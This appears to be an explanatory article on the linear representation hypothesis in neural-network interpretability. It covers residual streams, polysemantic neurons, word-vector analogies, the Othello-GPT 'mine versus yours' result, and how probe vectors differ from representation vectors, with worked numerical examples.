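# The linear representation hypothesis: neural network features as directions and as functions of the input

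## Activation vectors, directions and the basic claim

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a neural network records a feature of its input, such as "this text is about cats", by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, scaled by how strongly the feature is present. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained networks, apply the hypothesis mostly to large language models, which predict how a text continues. Nearly all of these models are transformers, and the easiest way to see what the terms mean is to follow a piece of text through one.

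### From text to next-token probabilities

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first replaces each token of the text with a row of *d* numbers from a table called the embedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. In large models, *d* is in the thousands. The row for "bank" is the same whether the text is about rivers or mortgages.

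A transformer keeps one list of *d* numbers for each token position and updates it layer by layer. The list at one layer and one position is an *activation vector*. The list as it is updated from the first layer to the last is the *residual stream*. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes transformers in these terms, following *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

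Each layer has two parts, an attention part and a feedforward part (also known as a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP). Each part takes vectors from the residual stream as its input, which is what "reading" from the stream means. It then computes a new vector of length *d* and adds it to the stream, which is "writing". If $h_{l-1}$ stands for the activations before layer *l*, then

$$h' = h_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}(h_{l-1}), \qquad h_l = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

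(The formulas leave out a rescaling step that most models apply before each read.)

Attention moves information between positions. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of "bank" in a text that also mentions water, mud and fish. Attention can bring information from those earlier words into the vector at "bank", which then reflects the riverbank sense. The feedforward part works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to *d* numbers.

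Because both parts only add to the activation vector, the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as central because it lets researchers split a model's computation into separate contributions.

At the end, the model multiplies the last vector by another matrix, the unembedding matrix. This produces one score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model picks the next token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

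### Directions, dot products and projection

An activation vector is a point in a space with *d* dimensions, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point. A direction is the way an arrow points, whatever its length.

Suppose that a layer had only two dimensions. Suppose also that the network marked texts about cats with multiples of the vector (0.6, 0.8), and texts in French with multiples of (0.8, −0.6). A French text that is mostly about cats might have a cat strength of 3 and a French strength of 1. The activation vector would then be

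3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2.6, 1.8).

The dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results, recovers the strengths. With the cat vector this gives 2.6 × 0.6 + 1.8 × 0.8 = 3, and with the French vector 2.6 × 0.8 − 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.

Both vectors in the example have length 1, so a point's dot product with either one equals its *projection*, which is how far the point lies along that direction. Dividing the dot product of two vectors by both their lengths gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The cat and French vectors are at right angles, so each reading measured only its own feature. If the angle between them were smaller, the cat reading would have included some of the French strength.

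Transformers already do this kind of reading when they compute a token's logit, which is the dot product of the last activation vector with that token's column in the unembedding matrix.

### Why researchers looked beyond single neurons

In the example, neither coordinate means anything by itself. The first, whose value here is 2.6, goes up when a text is about cats and also when it is in French. Coordinates in real networks mix features in the same way.

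The obvious place to look for features is the individual *neuron*, which Ferrando and colleagues define as a single number in the feedforward part, just after the nonlinear function. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point to neurons in the image model InceptionV1 that clearly detect curves, but they say such clean matches seem to be rare in large language models.

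Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and researchers call these neurons *polysemantic*. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Dreyer and colleagues of neurons near the output of the image classifier ResNet50. One neuron responded strongly to lipstick and to wild boars. Another responded to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks, and a third to hedge mazes and toy terriers. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe polysemantic neurons as widespread in large language models.

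The usual scores for polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several concepts, probably overstate how common it is in language models. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested neurons that these scores flag as polysemantic on words with several meanings. In about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated a flagged neuron, the two inputs shared a word form rather than expressing different concepts. A neuron that fires for both senses of "bank" may be responding to the word itself. Barez and colleagues use a stricter standard, counting a neuron as polysemantic only if changing its value also changes the model's behaviour on both concepts.

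Polysemantic neurons can arise in more than one way. A layer may store more features than it has dimensions (superposition), so that features have to share neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that rotating the feature directions is also enough, even when they stay at right angles. The cat and French vectors are an example of rotation, since two features fit into two dimensions without superposition. According to the same paper, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

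There is a more basic reason to ignore single coordinates in the residual stream. If we multiply all the vectors in the stream by an invertible matrix and build its inverse into the weights that read from the stream, the model's outputs stay exactly the same (again leaving aside the rescaling step), even though the coordinates now hold different numbers. Elhage and colleagues make this argument for word embeddings and name the residual stream as another space without special axes. The argument fails inside the feedforward part, because the nonlinear function there acts on each number separately. This gives neurons some special status and may encourage features to line up with them, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

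### The claim and its two sides

If neurons are the wrong unit, directions are the next candidate. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes the idea compactly. Let *f*(*x*) be the activation vector that a model produces for an input *x*. Then

$$f(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M,$$

where *M* is the total number of features.

Each feature appears in this sum in two forms. One is the function $z_i$, which takes an input and returns a number, the *feature strength*. For a cat feature, this could be 3 for a text full of cats and 0 for a tax form. The other is the direction $a_i$, the *representation vector*, along which the activations encode that number. This direction is the same for every input. A feature in the hypothesis's sense needs both, because a function might describe a property of texts that the network does not store, at least not in this form, and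 a direction has no meaning without a function.

"Linear" describes only how the strengths of features determine the activations. A network may need many layers of nonlinear computation to work out whether a text is about cats, and Elhage and colleagues expect almost all features to be nonlinear functions of the input. They also split the claim into two parts. The first is that activations can be described in terms of features that can be understood independently of one another. The second, which does not follow from the first, is that each of these features corresponds to a direction.

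Researchers usually also expect to be able to read features from activations. In Beckmann and Queloz's example, a large projection of an activation vector onto the "furriness" direction means that the model is representing the input as strongly involving furriness. In the two-dimensional example, the same vector was used to write a feature and to read it. The two vectors can differ when directions are not at right angles, so *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes representation vectors from *probe vectors*, whose dot product with the activations estimates a feature's strength.

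### From word vectors to a named hypothesis

The idea that directions carry meaning became prominent through work on word embeddings, which assign each word the same vector in every context. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that differences between these vectors seemed to capture relations between words. For example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", was close to the vector for "queen". This suggests that the difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen", so it makes sense to speak of a gender direction.

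This suggested testing word vectors with questions of the form "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?", where the answer is the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to *b* − *a* + *c*. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, designed a training method with such differences in mind. It fits the vectors so that the dot product of a word's vector with a context word's vector matches the logarithm of how often the two occur together, up to a constant for each word. The difference between two word vectors then reflects a ratio of frequencies. In their data, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" was 0.085 times as likely. For "water", which is related to both, the ratio was close to 1. The vector for "ice" minus the vector for "steam" should therefore have a large positive dot product with the context vector for "solid" and a negative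 one with that for "gas". GloVe vectors with 300 dimensions, trained on 42 billion tokens, gave the right answer to 75% of 19,544 analogy questions.

Accuracy was much lower on a broader test. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), with 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. They trained their own GloVe vectors with the original settings. The same vectors scored 80.4% on the older test and 28.5% on BATS, so worse vectors cannot explain the drop. The older test drew heavily on a few relations, with more than half of its semantic questions about countries and their capitals.

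Results on BATS varied widely between relations. A second set of vectors, which Gladkova and colleagues built from word counts, reached 77% on capitals and 71% on regular plurals, but 0% on pairs such as "fox" and "den". Scores were also low for synonyms and part-whole relations. As Gladkova and colleagues acknowledge, the low scores could mean either that the vectors do not contain these relations or that they contain them in a form that a fixed offset cannot retrieve.

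Even the successful results need careful interpretation. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, noted that researchers normally exclude the three words in the question from the possible answers. When Linzen lifted that rule, the nearest word to the computed point was the starting word *c* in 93% of cases, so the offset is often too small to bring the point closer to any other word. On plurals, ignoring the offset and answering with the nearest neighbour of *c* was right 70% of the time. The offset still helped, since the standard method beat this shortcut by 33 to 42 percentage points overall across three sets of vectors. Word analogies are decent evidence that some relations correspond to consistent directions, but poor evidence that relations in general do.

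The claim is more ambitious for transformers, because their activation vectors change with context and from layer to layer, and the features can be properties of a whole passage. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 of a "linear representation hypothesis" for neural networks in this broader sense, citing word vectors and interpretable neurons among their evidence. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traced the phrase back to a 1976 paper in cognitive science, where it meant that people picture numbers along a line, and to a 2001 paper on animal cognition, but neither use is related to the present one. Searching Google Scholar in December 2025, Lee, Canby and colleagues counted 2 new papers with the phrase in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. These counts include papers that argue against the hypothesis, so they measure only how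 widely the term is used.

Many of those papers use the hypothesis to justify a method rather than test it. The hypothesis matters in practice because, if a model stores features as directions, simple linear tools can read and change what it represents. A dot product measures how strongly a feature is present, and adding a multiple of the feature's vector strengthens or weakens it. In the two-dimensional example, adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) moves the activation vector from (2.6, 1.8) to (3.8, 3.4), which raises the cat strength from 3 to 5 and leaves the French strength at 1. Both operations take little compute even in the largest models, and someone who wants to know whether a model is representing a user as a child, or a request as dangerous, could check without working out the rest of the computation. If a model stores a property in some other way, the dot product can miss it and adding the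 vector can have unintended effects.

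## A feature as a function of the input

To find out whether a model stores a property as a direction, researchers first have to say exactly which property they mean. The description "about dogs" leaves it unclear whether a text about wolves or a recipe for hot dogs counts. Defining the feature as a function of the input removes this vagueness, because a function assigns a value to every input.

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng write *L* for the set of all texts and define a feature as a function $z : L \to \mathbb{R}$. Their examples include whether a text is a question, whether it is about dogs, and whether a number should come next. For a yes-or-no property, *z*(*x*) is 1 or 0. The value depends only on the text, so a feature exists whether or not any model represents it. We can therefore look for the same feature in different models, or in different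 layers of one model, and find that some of them lack it. (In models that predict text from left to right, the activation vector at a token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the input *x* is the text so far rather than the whole document.)

This definition is broad. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label ten texts yes or no, and each labeling counts as a feature. Requiring that features be readable from the activations still leaves too many. For example, we could pick a random vector *b* and define *z*(*x*) as its dot product with the activations. That function is readable by construction, but it probably means nothing. The linear representation hypothesis only has content once we decide which functions matter.

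### Which functions count

Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as arbitrary functions and were not satisfied. They point out that "cat" and "car" look like two features, while "cat + car" and "cat − car" look like mixtures of features. Linearity can't tell these apart. If the activations contain $z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2$, where $z_1$ is the cat strength and $z_2$ the car strength, then

$$z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 = (z_1+z_2)\,\frac{a_1+a_2}{2} + (z_1-z_2)\,\frac{a_1-a_2}{2}.$$

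The right-hand side is also a sum of fixed directions weighted by functions of the input, and it describes exactly the same activations. Its two functions are the mixtures, though, so picking out cat and car requires a further condition.

One candidate definition requires a feature to be a property humans can name. This excludes the random dot product and fits most of the examples in the literature, but it also excludes any property that a network has discovered but humans have not. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If it relied on some chemical structure unknown to biologists, we would want to call that structure a feature.

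Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they keep appearing in capable vision models. A property that shares a polysemantic neuron in today's models could also qualify, if a larger model would give it its own neuron. The definition allows for features that nobody understands. It also excludes mixtures such as "cat + car", assuming that large networks don't devote neurons to them. Elhage and colleagues admit that the definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, because identifying the features of an existing model requires knowing which properties would get their own neurons in a larger model that nobody has trained.

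Philosophers tend to care more about what a network does with a property. Beckmann and Queloz draw on recent work by Yetman and Williams, who hold that an internal state represents *X* only if it plays a causal role in the network's behaviour regarding *X*, in a way that helps explain why the network succeeds. Under this definition, a feature can be a variable that has no name, but not a property that a probe can read and the network ignores. Finding a feature therefore requires an experiment that changes the activations, not just a correlation between activations and inputs.

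It is simplest to keep the broad definition and treat the narrower ones as additional claims, either that people can name the function or that a network uses it. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the other.

### When the network gets it wrong

A network that tracks dogs will rarely compute "about dogs" exactly. The property a researcher has in mind is the *target function*. What the network's detector returns is the *computed function*. With made-up readings for four short texts, the two might compare like this:

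| Text | Target: about dogs? | Detector reading |
|---|---|---|
| The poodle barked all night. | 1 | 0.9 |
| Man's best friend needs a walk. | 1 | 0.2 |
| The wolf howled at the moon. | 0 | 0.7 |
| Please return the tax form. | 0 | 0.0 |

If the detector counts as firing above 0.5, it misses one dog text and fires on one wolf text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) has a measure for each kind of error. *Sensitivity* is the probability that the detector fires when the concept is present, and *specificity* is the probability that the concept is present when the detector fires. (Statisticians usually call this precision and use "specificity" for something else.) Both are one half in the table.

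Sensitivity is harder to measure, because it requires finding all the texts that contain the concept. Anthropic's researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of text for their relevance to each of four concepts, which they had previously matched with features inside another Claude model. One concept, the Golden Gate Bridge, was too rare to give enough data. The features for the other three concepts did not match them perfectly, and there was some evidence that several features together covered a broad topic. A researcher's label for a feature is therefore best read as a rough description of the function the feature computes.

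The wolf text raises a harder problem. The network may have a dog detector that made a mistake, or a detector for dogs and wolves that worked correctly. The same readings fit both descriptions. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. A network can *misrepresent* something only if there is a fact about what its internal state is supposed to represent, apart from what activates it.

Beckmann and Queloz describe a popular answer, that a state can have the *function* of representing *X* because of how it came about, where "function" means a purpose, like that of the heart. Activating the state for *Y* is then an error. They cite Mollo and Millière, who argue that training can supply such purposes because it selects internal states for their effects. If training strengthened our detector only because it helped to predict texts about dogs, then firing on wolves would be a misrepresentation.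 If the detector also helped with texts about wolves, by making words like "pack" more likely, firing on wolves would not be an error. In practice, nobody can reconstruct this history for most features, so researchers count errors by comparing activations with their own labels. That is fine for judging a detector as a tool, but it does not establish that the network has made a mistake.

### Hard cases

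"About tennis or written on a Tuesday" is not a function of the text, because someone could write the same sentence on a Monday and again on a Tuesday, and one input would then need two values. "About tennis or bearing a Tuesday date" depends only on the text, so it is a feature under the broad definition. We can also name it, in the sense that this phrase describes it. It fails the causal definition unless some network treats tennis and Tuesdays alike.

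A linear probe could find this feature anyway. Let $z_1$ be 1 for tennis texts and $z_2$ be 1 for texts with a Tuesday date, and 0 otherwise. The sum $z_1 + z_2$ is at least 1 when either property holds and 0 when neither does, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the two groups perfectly. If both features are readable by dot products, adding their probe vectors gives a classifier for the disjunction, even if nothing in the network ever combines them. (The sum is 2 when both properties hold, so the exact value of the disjunction does not come for free, only the yes-or-no answer.)

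By contrast, no weighted sum of $z_1$ and $z_2$ can classify an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two properties holds. Suppose that $w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + c$ were positive exactly when the exclusive-or is true. Then *c* could not be positive, because neither property holds when both strengths are 0. Both $w_1 + c$ and $w_2 + c$, the scores when only one property holds, would have to be positive. Adding these gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c > 0$, and since *c* is not positive, $w_1 + w_2 + c$ would be positive too. But this is the score when both properties hold, so it should not be positive. If all four combinations are equally common, such a classifier can be right at most 75% of the time.

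A linear probe that does much better than this must be using something in the activations besides the two original features. The online discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* grew out of experiments that found such probes. Probes on Llama-2-13B, a language model from Meta, could read seemingly useless exclusive-ors, such as whether a text contained exactly one of the words "true" and "banana". After the experimenter shuffled the model's weights, a probe for a similar exclusive-or no longer beat the 75% baseline, so the effect seems to depend on what the model learned in training.

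The participants did not settle on an explanation. One suggestion was that the model computes feature A slightly differently when feature B is present, perhaps because the same attention heads handle both. If the difference is consistent, a probe could use it to detect the exclusive-or of A and B, even if the model doesn't compute the exclusive-or for any purpose. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, distinguished "basic" features from "derived" ones and expected activations to vary less along the directions of the derived ones. If either account is right, a function of the input can be easy to read from the activations even when it is only a by-product of other computations.

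Whether a feature about the coming output fits the definition depends on how it is worded. "The next word in the original document is a number" is not a function of the text so far, because two documents can share an opening and then diverge. "A number is a likely continuation" is a function of that text, and so is "this model gives numbers a probability above one half". But the last function depends on the model's weights, so it does not exist independently of the model in the way that Garg, Kleinberg and Peng have in mind.

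The last difficulty is that some features are yes-or-no and others are graded. A probe for a yes-or-no feature only has to read above some threshold when the feature is present and below it otherwise. For a graded feature, such as how positive a review is, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng require the reading to be within a small error of the true value. Graded features also test more of the hypothesis. If we ignore all other features, "absent" and "present" are just two points, which always differ by a fixed vector. With three levels, the step from 0 to 2 has to be exactly twice the step from 0 to 1, a requirement Anthropic calls "intensity as scaling".

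Whether a graded feature counts as linearly represented can depend on the scale we use to measure it. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) describes a hypothetical model that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between them. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, but we could just as well call it a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity the model needs for Newton's law.

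### Black and white, or mine and yours

The same ambiguity led to a disagreement about a model that plays the board game Othello. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move flips any of the opponent's discs that lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. A move can flip discs far across the board, so working out the position from a list of moves takes some computation.

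*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The training data gave each game only as a list of squares, without the rules or any picture of the board. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this. When Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

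They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20% at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29% on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer of ReLU units reduced the error rate to 1.7%.

The model also used this information. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output matched a board with one disc changed, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. They concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way". The result looked like a serious counterexample to the hypothesis, because the model relied on a property that linear probes could barely decode.

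Nanda and colleagues took the same model and changed the labels. Instead of asking whether a disc was black or white, they asked whether it belonged to the current player ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). They report these accuracies, with the range covering the different layers:

| Labels for each square | Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 62.2–75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 63.4–98.7% |
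| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 90.9–99.6% |

The new labels contain the same information as the old ones, provided we know whose turn it is. For an occupied square, let *c*(*x*) be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let *t*(*x*) be +1 when black is the current player and −1 when white is. Finally, let *m*(*x*) be +1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Then

$$m(x) = t(x)\,c(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad c(x) = t(x)\,m(x).$$

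Suppose the network adds *m*(*x*)*a* to its activations, for some fixed vector *a*. A black disc contributes +*a* when black is the current player and −*a* when white is, so its contribution changes sign every turn. A probe for "black" would need to give the same reading for *a* and −*a*, but a dot product gives opposite readings. Adding information about whose turn it is does not help, because color is again an exclusive-or. A disc is black when exactly one of the statements "white is the current player" and "this disc is mine" is true. The black-and-white probes still did better than chance, partly because empty squares are the same under both sets of labels.

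A nonlinear probe can compute the colour, since *c* = |*t* + *m*| − 1 and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. In a write-up of the original experiments, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda speculates that the earlier nonlinear probe had learned an exclusive-or of this kind. If so, the probe was computing the colour from two linear features, and its success was little evidence of how the network stored the board.

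Nanda found support for this explanation by training linear probes for black and white on only odd-numbered or only even-numbered moves. The probes were almost perfectly accurate. The same player makes every move in each set, so "black" and "mine" are the same function up to a sign. The probes also worked reasonably well on the other player's moves once Nanda reversed their output. The result of a linearity test can therefore depend on which positions are in the dataset, even when the model, layer and labels stay the same. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only if it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the data.

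Elhage and colleagues note that we can redescribe some nonlinear representations as linear ones with "more exotic features", so it is fair to suspect that relabelling can rescue the hypothesis from any counterexample. But "mine" and "yours" are not exotic features, because the rules of Othello treat the two players alike, and a model that predicts moves for both can use a single procedure if it tracks whose disc is whose. The linear representation was also predicted in advance. According to Nanda's write-up, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had bet on an underlying linear representation in a discussion with Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both papers and expected a truly nonlinear one.

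The interventions are even stronger evidence. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc in the model's representation by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer. The model then made an average of 0.10 errors per position, about as good as the 0.12 from an earlier and much more complicated method. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" vector, the average was 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the older method. After these interventions, the activations represent a different board from the one in the game the model has seen, and the model predicts moves that are legal on the altered board.

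The board state explains only part of how the model works. Nanda and colleagues also found an unexpected linear feature for whether a disc had just been flipped. Subtracting its vector reduced the errors on the correspondingly altered board from 1.69 to 0.49. Late in the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board state, so the model may have a shortcut for nearly full boards.

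Later work supports the main finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found a linear representation of the board in Othello-GPT that affects the model's predictions at certain layers. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned very similar board features.

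The right function is unusually easy to find in Othello, because the rules are known and there are only a few sensible ways to describe a square. Even so, researchers first chose the wrong one. No comparable rules define the properties of ordinary text. When a linear probe fails on a language model, the model may store the property nonlinearly, or it may store a closely related property that nobody has tested.

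## Writing and reading a feature: two different vectors

In the example with cats and French, the same vector could be used to write and read a feature only because the two features' vectors were at right angles. In general, writing and reading a feature require different vectors, so "the direction of a feature" is ambiguous.

### Two claims about linearity

*Linear representation* is the name for the claim stated earlier, that a layer's activations are a weighted sum of representation vectors:

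$$f(x) = \sum_j z_j(x)\,a_j.$$

*Linear accessibility* is the claim that we can get the strengths back with dot products. For each feature there is a probe vector $b_i$ such that

$$b_i \cdot f(x) \approx z_i(x).$$

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng make this exact by requiring every reading on a chosen set of inputs to be within an allowed error ε of the feature's true strength. The choice of inputs matters, as it did for the Othello probes.

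If both claims hold, substituting the first formula into the second gives what a probe vector actually reads:

$$b_i \cdot f(x) = \sum_j z_j(x)\,(b_i \cdot a_j) = z_i(x)\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j(x)\,(b_i \cdot a_j).$$

For an accurate reading, $b_i \cdot a_i$ must be close to 1 and the last sum, the *interference*, must be close to 0. Interference is the error that other features cause. Feature *j* raises the reading for feature *i* if $b_i \cdot a_j$ is positive and lowers it if $b_i \cdot a_j$ is negative.

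So a probe vector has to be nearly orthogonal to the *representation* vectors of the other features. It doesn't have to be orthogonal to their probe vectors, and the representation vectors don't have to be orthogonal to one another, because the formula contains no dot products between two probe vectors or between two representation vectors.

### An example with cats and happiness

Suppose that a layer has two dimensions and stores two features, "about cats" and "happy", with these vectors:

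| Feature | Representation vector | Probe vector |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | $a_{\text{cat}} = (1, 0)$ | $b_{\text{cat}} = (1, -1)$ |
| Happy | $a_{\text{happy}} = (1, 1)$ | $b_{\text{happy}} = (0, 1)$ |

A cheerful text that mentions a cat might have a cat strength of 2 and a happy strength of 3. Its activation vector is then

2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1) = (5, 3).

The cat probe vector gives 5 − 3 = 2, and the happy probe vector gives 3. Both values are exactly right, even though the two representation vectors are only 45 degrees apart. The cat probe vector is at right angles to $a_{\text{happy}}$, so happiness has no effect on its result.

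If we use $a_{\text{cat}}$ to read the cat strength instead, we get 5. The extra 3 is interference from happiness, because $a_{\text{cat}} \cdot a_{\text{happy}} = 1$.

The opposite mistake is to write with a probe vector. The table shows the readings before and after we add each of the cat vectors to the activations:

| Activations | Cat | Happy |
|---|---|---|
| Original: (5, 3) | 2 | 3 |
| After adding $a_{\text{cat}}$: (6, 3) | 3 | 3 |
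| After adding $b_{\text{cat}}$: (6, 2) | 4 | 2 |

Adding $a_{\text{cat}}$ changes only the cat strength, but adding $b_{\text{cat}}$ raises the cat strength by 2 and lowers the happy strength by 1, because (1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − 1 × (1, 1). Steering a model with $b_{\text{cat}}$ would therefore make its text more about cats and also a little less happy.

A feature's probe vector depends on the representation vectors of the layer's other features. If $a_{\text{happy}}$ were (0, 1), the probe vector for cats would be (1, 0), even though the representation vector for cats would be unchanged. When there are as many features as dimensions and no representation vector is a linear combination of the others, we can make the representation vectors the columns of a matrix and invert it. The rows of the inverse are the probe vectors.

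When the space has more dimensions than features, many probe vectors work equally well. If we add a third coordinate that neither feature uses, (1, −1, *c*) reads the cat strength perfectly for any number *c*. Two researchers could therefore train probes for the same feature on the same layer and get different vectors that are both correct.

### One claim without the other

A layer can represent features linearly without making them linearly accessible. Suppose our two-dimensional layer also stores a third feature, "formal", with the representation vector (0, 1). A perfect cat probe vector needs a first coordinate of 1 to read cats correctly, and then a second coordinate of −1 to ignore happiness. But if the probe vector is (1, −1), its reading falls by 1 for every unit of formality, so no perfect cat probe vector exists.

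The features may still be recoverable without dot products. If every text has at most one of the three features, cat texts lie on the horizontal axis, happy texts on the diagonal and formal texts on the vertical axis. A simple rule other than a dot product can then tell the texts apart and recover each feature's strength. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove that reading with dot products takes more dimensions in general, as the next section explains.

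Linear accessibility is useful within the network as well as to researchers, because a neuron in the next layer also starts by taking a dot product with the activations and so can pick out a linearly accessible feature in one step. Elhage and colleagues gave this as a reason to expect linear representations, assuming that linear representation makes features accessible. The formal feature shows that interference can prevent a linearly represented feature from being linearly accessible.

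The reverse can also happen. A 2023 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work, considers a network with one neuron for each combination of colour and shape, in the order red square, red circle, green square, green circle. The probe vector (1, 1, 0, 0) detects red perfectly, yet the note argues that we shouldn't describe this network as having a "red" feature.

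No fixed vector can write "red" for both shapes. Turning a green square into a red square changes the activations by (1, 0, −1, 0), but turning a green circle into a red circle changes them by (0, 1, 0, −1). Adding the average of these two changes to a green square gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5), which doesn't correspond to any object. A successful probe is therefore not enough to show that a network represents a property linearly.

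### How far apart the two vectors can be

In the cat example, each feature's two vectors are 45 degrees apart. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove in their Proposition 9 that the angle can be almost 90 degrees, even when a layer stores far more features than it has dimensions. At the same time, the representation vectors of different features can all point in almost the same direction, and so can their probe vectors.

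Their construction starts with nearly orthogonal vectors of length 1. There is one for each feature, $c_i$, and two extra ones, $a^*$ and $b^*$. Then they set

$$a_i = c_i + \lambda a^*, \qquad b_i = c_i + \lambda b^*.$$

With two features, four dimensions and λ = 3, this could give

$$a_1 = (1,0,3,0), \quad a_2 = (0,1,3,0), \quad b_1 = (1,0,0,3), \quad b_2 = (0,1,0,3).$$

Here $b_1 \cdot a_1 = 1$ and $b_1 \cdot a_2 = 0$, so $b_1$ reads the first feature perfectly. But the cosine similarity of $a_1$ and $b_1$ is only 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees, while that of $a_1$ and $a_2$ is 0.9. This happens because both representation vectors have a large shared component in the third coordinate, where the probe vectors are zero, and the probe vectors have a large component in the fourth coordinate, where the representation vectors are zero.

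This arrangement is fragile. If anything else in the network adds noise to the fourth coordinate, the probe vectors multiply it by three. Proposition 11 rules out such cases by limiting the lengths of the vectors. The dot product of $a_i$ and $b_i$ has to be at least 1 − ε, and we get the cosine similarity by dividing the dot product by both lengths. If no vector is longer than γ, then

$$\cos(a_i, b_i) \ge \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}.$$

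If all vectors have length at most 1 and the readings are perfect, each feature's two vectors must be identical, and different features must be at right angles. Many descriptions of the hypothesis assume this arrangement, but it depends heavily on the length limit. With lengths of up to 1.1, two perfectly readable features can have representation vectors just 56 degrees apart.

The lengths of $a_i$ and $b_i$ depend on the units we choose for feature strength. Doubling all the strengths halves $a_i$ and doubles $b_i$, so only the product of the lengths matters. Penalising large weights when training a probe favours short probe vectors, which tends to bring $b_i$ closer to the direction of $a_i$.

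The two kinds of vector also appear in sparse autoencoders, whose encoder weights read features and whose decoder weights write them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng say there has been some confusion about which set of weights holds the "true" feature vectors, and they answer that each feature has both a reading vector and a writing vector.

### What happens when the coordinates change

The two vectors not only point in different directions but are also different kinds of mathematical object. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* by changing the coordinates of the activations.

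Suppose that we multiply every activation vector by an invertible matrix *A*. Representation vectors are parts of activation vectors, so they change in the same way, and *a* becomes *Aa*. A probe vector has to keep giving the same readings, so it has to undo the change. It becomes $(A^{-1})^\top b$, the inverse transpose of *A* times *b*, because then

$$\left((A^{-1})^\top b\right) \cdot (Ah) = b^\top A^{-1} A h = b \cdot h$$

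for every activation vector *h*.

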